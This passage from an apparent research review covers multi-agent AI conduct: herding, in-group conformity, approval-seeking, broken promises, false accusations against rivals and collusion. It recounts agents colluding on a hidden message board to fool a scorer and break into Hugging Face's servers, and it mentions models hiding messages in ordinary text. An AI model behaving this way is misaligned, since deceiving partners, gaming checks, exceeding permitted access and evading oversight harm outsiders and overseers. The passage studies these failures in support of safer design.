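The average divergence among language models was about nine times as large as among people when agents saw only the counts, and about four times as large when popular songs also appeared first. The comparison is rough because the people chose among different songs and downloaded them, while the models saw only titles and lyrics. Comparisons between populations of the same model are more reliable, and they show that early choices had a lasting influence. When popular songs appeared first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did, in all 13 models. A high count among such agents may therefore reflect little more than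 which agents happened to choose first. Every model herded to some extent, but reasoning models and models with higher scores on a general intelligence index herded less.

### Who the peers are

An agent's response to its peers can also depend on who they are. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' in 13.3 percent of cases. The researchers then told each model which peers belonged to its own group, with groups defined as AI or human, same or different model family, or simply "Blue" and "Green". In some tests, an eighth peer gave the correct answer.

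| Group of the wrong majority | No correct peer | Correct peer from the model's own group | Correct peer from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The figures are the rates at which models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the three kinds of group. Models followed their own group more and the other group less, although the labels carried no information about who was right. The effect on dissent is more troubling for anyone who relies on warnings, because a correct peer from the other group made models more likely to adopt their own group's mistake, and a correct peer from their own group did not help them resist it.

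When peers had no group label, asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity, to 6.7 percent. It also removed most of the group effects. These effects were much smaller than in the human experiment that inspired the study, where conformity ranged from 8 percent with a majority from another group to 58 percent with a majority from one's own. The models resisted outsiders, except for human majorities, which they followed about as often as peers without a label.

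### Sorting good influence from bad

Yibo Hu's *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) showed why it is difficult, on questions of fact, for an agent to keep the helpful influence of its peers and discard the rest. When an agent changes its answer under peer pressure, the change is harmful if the original answer was right. To block only harmful changes, the agent would have to know when its original answer was right, and if it knew that, it would have little need for its peers.

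Hu measured how well signals from inside a model, such as its stated confidence, could separate right original answers from wrong ones. Each signal's score was the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six model families, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. A filter based on confidence could catch about 95 percent of harmful changes, but it would also block most of the helpful ones.

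When agents revised their answers together, the outcome depended heavily on their initial answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right ended with 71 to 100 percent of their answers correct, while groups that began mostly wrong ended with at most 32 percent correct. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents did not change this. Mixed opinions did help, as models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when a panel was unanimously wrong as when its answers were mixed.

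In most of these tests, agents saw only how many peers had chosen each answer. Peers who gave evidence could help more, because they would add information the agent did not have. Evidence from peers matters less, though, when an agent is judging conduct than when it is judging facts. An agent in Vaid's experiments could recognise a cheat by comparing the code with its instructions, as the AI reviewer did almost every time. Many agents copied cheats anyway, so they needed a stronger commitment to the rule more than a better way to detect cheating.

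### Applause and benefit

Approval adds a further problem, because peers may applaud things that don't benefit them. Suppose a scheduling agent earns a point for every vote from its peers and has an hour to spare. It can pack its jobs more tightly, which would save the other groups 2 units without anyone noticing, or write a cheerful status update that saves them nothing but wins six votes. An agent that works for votes writes the update, while one with a prosocial weight packs the jobs.

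An agent can win approval by harming its audience. For example, voters may reward a claim they do not know is false. Batu El and James Zou reported in 2025 that language models trained to win over simulated audiences became more successful but also more deceptive.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, the social network where Manik and Wang looked for warnings between agents. In *MoltNet*, they collected the activity of 148,335 agents during the network's first month and concluded that agents post more after receiving many upvotes and drift away from their stated personas, the short descriptions of interests that agents publish.

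To test the effect on posting, they calculated what share of an agent's posts came after its most upvoted one, and treated anything above half as a sign of increased activity. The smoothed share was about 60 percent for the agents with the most approval and fell to about 35 percent for those near the middle of the ranking. Half is not quite the right benchmark, though. If the top post fell at random among an agent's *n* posts, the average share after it would be

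(*n* − 1) / 2*n*

The figure expected by chance is 43 percent for an agent with seven posts, the average on Moltbook, and 33 percent for one with three. The middling agents' figure could therefore be close to chance. The most popular agents' figure is above chance, but their biggest success may have tended to come early, without any change in how often they posted.

The evidence on personas has a similar weakness. Among 9,214 agents with a usable persona and at least three posts, 71 percent wrote posts less similar to their persona after their most upvoted post than before it. But agents generally strayed from their personas as they spent more time on the network, so some would have strayed without the upvotes. A wave of automated posts that created digital tokens also made up 57 percent of all posts that month, and an agent that joined the wave after its most upvoted post would appear to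 have strayed from its persona.

It is also unclear how many of these choices the agents made themselves. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) cites a security firm's finding that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered accounts, and that the network had no way to check whether an agent was acting on its own. Most of those accounts never posted or commented, but it is still unclear whether the rest acted on their own. A person who sees a post succeed may tell the agent to write more like it, and the data would look the same as if the agent had responded to the votes.

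### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they came to do this together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

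OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret string. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken this way. The agents ran in separate environments but used the same store of software packages. One agent, stuck on an impossible task, discovered that it could leave messages in the store as folder names. Other agents found the messages and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

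Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags, which would have been enough to pass. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They began several projects to fool this scorer, and hoped to learn how it worked from data held by Hugging Face. On 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, and another reproduced the method and posted it on the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent soon joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. About 700 agents took part in all.

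The agents often cooperated well with one another. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, to give the others information about the scorer. They also developed conventions for managing shared files, which many agents respected, such as posting a "hold" to stop others from changing them. None of this protected Hugging Face, because it was outside the group. Agents whose prosocial weight counted only one another's payoffs could have behaved the same way.

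METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the board's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the motive agents mentioned most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to credentials and shared infrastructure.

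These reasons do not establish that the agents joined out of conformity. Every agent with an impossible task stood to gain from fooling the scorer, so an agent that cared only about its own result could also have joined. Participation rose from about 20 percent of the board to over 90 percent after an agent confirmed that the method worked. This rise resembles the copying in Vaid's experiments, but self-interested agents would also have joined on learning that an attack was possible. Some agents may have treated assignments from others as instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. The scope METR had agreed with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

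The investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR warns that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, which may have made the agents' reasons look better than they were. The 90 percent figure describes agents already using a board largely devoted to cheating. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious.

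### What defenders of peer influence can reply

Advocates of norms can answer that agents who learn from their peers' conduct can also learn from their peers' objections. Vaid's warnings prevented most of the copying when they arrived before the system had accepted a cheat. Agents on Moltbook also objected to misconduct without any researcher asking them to. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about the wave of automated token posts in communities devoted to other subjects. Of these, 305 were complaints, some from communities that the wave had not reached. A complaint may not stop an offender, but it can show newcomers that a common practice is not approved.

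Designers can also change what agents see of one another. They could ask each agent to record its own answer before it sees its peers' answers, and avoid listing options in order of popularity. They could also keep rejected attempts to cheat out of the shared record, which Vaid suggests testing. These changes would still let agents learn from good examples.

Advocates of prosocial reward can reply that votes are only a stand-in for welfare, and that designers can reward results instead. If the cluster's operator measured how much sooner other groups' jobs finished, the agent that packed its jobs tightly would get credit and the agent that wrote the cheerful update would not. Vaid's main recommendation is similar: a system should accept code only after it passes hidden tests, which agents cannot satisfy by tailoring their code to the visible ones. Rewarding results is harder when the benefit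 is private, because the operator then has to rely on what the groups report.

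## How dishonest agents exploit each arrangement

Every way of getting agents to cooperate requires some trust. An operator that rewards groups for self-reported results has to trust those reports, informal agreements depend on promises, norms often depend on reports of misconduct, and a prosocial agent relies on its partners not to take advantage of it. A dishonest agent gains most by lying about whatever the others cannot check.

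### Broken promises

An agent can exploit an informal agreement by promising to cooperate, hiding its intention to defect until others have acted on the promise, and then defecting. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, measured how often language models break promises in six games, each played once. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, three sizes of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and two Qwen3 models. In each prompt, they told the model what it and two to four other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice.

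The models broke their promises in 56.6 percent of situations, ranging from 29.4 percent for the smaller Qwen3 model to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers also calculated who would gain from each breach if everyone else kept their word. When a model could gain from a breach without harming the group, it made such a breach 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 38.4 percent when it could gain only at the group's expense.

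These rates are probably weak evidence of deliberate lying, because the researchers wrote the promises and told the models to maximise their own payoff. An AI judge read the reasons given for 20,428 breaches and found that most models seldom acknowledged breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were maximising payoff without reflecting on the promise. But the researchers asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed the breach and not mentioned it.

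### Breaches planned in advance

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied promises that agents make themselves. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and say, made a public announcement, heard the others' announcements and then chose an action. It then saw what the others had done and rated how much it trusted each of them. The table shows how often agents acted against their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

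| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma: five diners split the bill equally | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol bar: going out is fun only if under half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Shared lake: too large a total catch leaves everyone with nothing | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma: one player must give something up or everyone loses more | 29% | 62% | 66% |
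| Public goods: the group shares a pool of contributions | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link: everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Averaged over all 18 combinations, agents broke 49 percent of their announcements. In about four fifths of these breaches, the agent's private plan already named a different action from the one it then announced. The share of breaches planned this way was above 90 percent where breaches were most common, but only 4.5 percent for GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where agents mostly changed their minds after hearing the others. The planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

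A broken promise is sometimes harmless. In the diner's dilemma, each diner gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but a diner always gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish. GPT-5.2 agents promised to order the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and got 2 each. Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and they averaged 2.99 even though they rated one another as thoroughly untrustworthy.

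### Whether partners adapt

Some agents became more honest over the ten rounds, but this did not always make them more cooperative. Claude agents broke every promise in the first round of the diner's dilemma and only 6 percent in the second. Their payoff stayed at 2 because they kept ordering the expensive dish and mostly stopped promising not to. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2's rate of broken promises fell from 97 to 5 percent, yet its payoff ended at about 5, the amount each agent gets if nobody contributes. Claude's rate fell from 100 to 8 percent in the same game, and its payoff rose from 5 to 6.07, compared with 7.5 if everyone contributes fully. Other agents hardly changed, and Llama broke more than 80 percent of its promises in every round of that game.

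Mixed groups produced clearer winners and losers. In the diner's dilemma, a lone Llama agent averaged 0.82 among four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama took the others' announcements as commitments and ordered cheap meals in response, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as non-binding. The lone Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after hearing the others' promises.

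This explanation does not fit all the results. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents averaged 4.38 and the GPT-5.2 agents 1.53. A payoff gap also doesn't necessarily mean one agent took something from another. In the bar game, a lone Claude agent averaged at least 7.4 among four Llama agents, which got almost nothing because they kept saying they would go out and then stayed home.

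### What enforcement leaves open

Enforcement removes the gain from breaking a promise. In the diner's dilemma, a fine of more than 3.8 for ordering the expensive dish makes the cheap dish the better choice, whatever anyone has announced.

Dishonest agents can also take advantage when the other side has to act first. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models cross a board of coloured squares, where each player may need the other's chips to reach the goal. In one version, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves without having to keep their word. Once a player's partner had paid for its moves, the player had no reason to pay in return. Contracts made the payments automatic, and in one version a player that could not pay what it had promised scored zero. The paper found that contracts the models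 negotiated themselves could produce better outcomes than ordinary trading.

A dishonest agent can still lie before signing. Wyse and colleagues give the example of a person who would trade ten oranges for one apple but hides this to get a better rate. Lies about what is for sale can do more damage. Suppose a daytime slot is worth 5 to a buyer on a fast machine and 1 on a slow one. The seller knows the machine is slow but says it is fast, and the buyer signs a contract to pay 4. The buyer loses 3, and enforcement leaves it worse off, because without a binding contract it could have refused to pay once it discovered the lie. The buyer could protect itself by making payment depend on when its job finishes, which an enforcer can check.

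A dishonest agent can also exploit vague wording. In one type of contract that Wyse and colleagues tested, a judge model turned the negotiation into a list of payments, and both players had to approve the list. In another, the judge reread the whole conversation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the proposed move. The second type can handle situations that a fixed list omits, but an agent could phrase a promise so that its partner and the judge understand it differently.

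Finally, an agent can do less work than it was paid for. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) predicts that when people delegate tasks to AI systems, the hidden choices will be which model the agent uses and how much computation it uses. Suppose one group pays another group's agent to check a dataset, and the agent can save 1.5 by using a cheaper model that misses more errors. If inspections catch this one time in ten, the penalty has to be more than 15 to deter it. A platform that cannot impose that penalty is left with the kind of gap Huang and colleagues describe in their theorem on incomplete contracts.

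### False reports about rivals

Norms don't require a signed agreement, but if nobody sees everything, enforcement depends on agents reporting each other's breaches, and a dishonest agent can report an innocent rival. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in three simulated environments in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. In the first, marketing agents wrote product posts and competed for simulated users' votes. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request, and the one more users preferred won the round. In the third, fishing agents shared a lake that overfishing could ruin. The written norms were adapted from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards, and agents could report one another for breaking them.

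Half the agents in each run were misaligned. The researchers made some of these by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three environments. They made others by prompting them with instructions ranging from winning at all costs to using reports as a weapon. Runs lasted 15 rounds, with 16 to 64 agents in the marketing and chatbot environments and 4 to 20 at the lake.

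Under the simplest rule, a single report removed the accused agent for the rest of the run. Fine-tuned misaligned agents broke the norms more often than the others, and in the marketing and chatbot environments they also filed a much larger share of false reports, though nobody had trained or told them to. Honest agents were removed almost as quickly as misaligned ones. A false report in these environments benefits the agent that files it, because removing any rival leaves more votes or wins for the rest.

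At the lake, the same fine-tuned agents reported mostly accurately. An agent that overfishes reduces everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting a real offender. Ye and Steinhardt take this difference as evidence that the agents lied when it was useful to them. Agents instructed to win at all costs lied in both settings, and they filed so many false reports at the lake that most agents were gone within three rounds.

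### Scoring the reporters

A platform can check reports before acting on them. Ye and Steinhardt had a small language model read the accused agent's recent actions and remove the agent only if the breach was clear. This helped, but a liar faced no penalty when the check rejected its report and could file another. Removing agents whose reports failed the check solved that problem but also punished agents that had made honest mistakes.

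Their most reliable rule gives each agent a score based on its past reports:

score = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

Here *v* is the number of the agent's reports that the check confirmed, *f* is the number it rejected, and *k* sets the size of the penalty. A new agent's score starts at two thirds. When an agent reports a rival, the platform adds the agent's score to a running total for that rival, and checks the rival only when the total reaches two thirds. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. If *k* is 3, a single false report halves the new agent's score to one third, so its next report leads to a check only if another agent also reports that rival.

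The penalty grows with each false report because a liar could otherwise protect its score by mixing in true reports. The table compares the formula with two simpler versions.

| Past reports | False reports count once | Each counts three times | Penalty grows each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 true, 5 false | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 20 true, 20 false | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

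The growing penalty eventually silences honest agents too. An honest agent whose reports are right 90 percent of the time has a score of 0.73 after 10 reports, 0.36 after 100 and 0.06 after 1,000. This would hardly matter in a run of 15 rounds, but a permanent platform would have to stop counting old mistakes.

The next table shows how well each rule separated agents that broke norms from those that did not. A value of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns of figures are for fine-tuned misaligned agents, and the last gives each rule's worst result across all 12 combinations of environment and type of misaligned agent.

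| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Score, false reports count once | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Score, growing penalty | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The best rule had half the simplest rule's rate of wrongful removals at the same rate of correct removals. However, when the prompt explicitly told agents to abuse the reporting system, removing false reporters worked better than the growing penalty in all three environments, because these agents lied so often that they were soon removed.

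All the improved rules depend on the model that checks reports. If a dishonest agent can word a misleading post so that the checker accepts it, honest agents that report the post will lose their standing. Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that tried to fool the checker. They also used a language model to decide which agents had really broken the norms, and its decisions matched those of a more expensive model for 81 to 89 percent of agents.

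### Selfish partners of prosocial agents

A selfish agent may not need to lie to exploit a prosocial one. On the cluster, a prosocial agent gets 0 with a selfish partner and 2 with another prosocial agent. If a share *f* of its partners are selfish, it averages 2(1 − *f*). Once more than half are selfish, it averages less than the 1 it would get if everyone defected.

Certifying agents as prosocial, as Huang and colleagues propose, would help a prosocial agent or its user choose better partners, though it would not change how the agent treats a selfish partner it already has. The choice of partners can matter a great deal. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which the cooperation rate rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when language-model agents in public goods games could cut ties with defectors.

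Certification gives selfish agents a reason to pretend to be prosocial. Suppose prosocial agents deal only with certified partners, and a selfish agent passes the test with probability *e*. It gets 3 from a prosocial partner if it passes and 1 from another selfish agent if it fails, for an average of 1 + 2*e*. A prosocial agent that deals only with other prosocial agents gets 2, so pretending gives a higher payoff than being prosocial if the test passes more than half of selfish agents. The test must also cover the agent that later does the work, since a developer could submit one program and run another.

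A prosocial agent can also lose out to partners who exaggerate their needs. Wyse and colleagues point out that people who give an agent their bank details would not want it to donate their money freely or accept a bad deal because the other side asked nicely. They argue that an agent should put its user first and cooperate only when both sides gain. That would protect the user but rule out the sacrifices that let prosocial agents do better than a contract.

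### Cooperation that harms outsiders

Agents that are honest with one another can still cooperate at someone else's expense. Suppose a third group runs its jobs on the cluster at night and loses 1.5 for every large job that is moved to the night. If both scheduling agents wait until night, together they gain 2 compared with running immediately, while the night group loses 3. A contract or norm between the two agents would make this outcome stable.

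A prosocial weight could prevent this only if it covers the night group. Waiting would then change the total payoff by −1 + 2 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the agent would run its jobs at once however large its λ. If the weight covers only the two scheduling agents, they will wait.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews how governments and markets fight collusion and how the same methods might work on AI agents. Collusion is easiest when a few participants meet repeatedly, can see what the others do and can punish anyone who stops colluding. The same conditions support useful cooperation. Agents may not need an explicit agreement to collude, since Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Motwani and colleagues showed in 2024 that language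 models can also hide messages to one another in ordinary text.

Penalties can reduce collusion if the platform can recognise it. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues, two competing platforms learned to keep prices high, but collusion fell almost to zero as the researchers raised the penalty for pricing above the market average.

Regulators can also deter collusion by offering leniency to the first participant to confess. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros because it had revealed the cartel. Suppose collusion earns each of two agents 2, investigators discover it a quarter of the time, and each agent's fine is then 6. If both stay silent, each expects 0.5. If the first to confess keeps its 2 and pays no fine, confessing is better whatever the other does. This puts the agents in a prisoner's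 dilemma, where neither can trust the other to stay silent.

Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. In this example, one agent would gain 2 and the other would lose 4 in each round, so the scheme would fail. It would be profitable if the fine were below 4. Agents might also accuse innocent rivals, as they did in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, and a regulator would struggle to check an accusation based on another model's internal workings.

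Designers can also make collusion harder by hiding rivals' actions, delaying information about them, or mixing agents from different developers. Keppo and colleagues found in 2025 that language models colluded less when there were more of them and they were more varied. But agents that cannot see one another's conduct also cannot enforce useful norms, and limits on communication hinder honest agreements.

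Punishing colluders is harder with AI agents than with companies. A developer can release a slightly changed copy of a banned agent under a new name at almost no expense. It may also be impossible to say which agent or training decision caused the collusion. The most basic problem is that the same conduct can be harmless or harmful depending on who else it affects. The two scheduling agents behave identically whether or not a night group exists, so an overseer that watches only the agents cannot tell whether they are doing harm. It has to find out how outsiders are affected, and outsiders may exaggerate their losses.

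### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Typical deception | Safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal agreement | Promising to cooperate, then defecting | Repeated dealings, or an enforced contract | Agents may learn to announce their defection honestly and still not cooperate |
| Contract | Lying before signing, or cutting effort that nobody sees | Payment tied to results, and random inspections | Some results are hard to measure, and vague terms depend on the judge |
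| Programs that read one another | Showing one program and running another | A trusted computer that runs the submitted program | Everyone has to trust whoever controls that computer |
| Norm with peer reports | Accusing innocent rivals | Checks on reports, and a score for each reporter | The checker can make mistakes, and agents may learn to fool it |
| Prosocial agents | Posing as prosocial, or exaggerating needs | Certification and a choice of partners | A developer can change an agent after certification |
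| Any of these, used against outsiders | Hiding the agreement or the harm it does | Monitoring, penalties and leniency for the first to confess | Measures that prevent collusion can also prevent useful cooperation |
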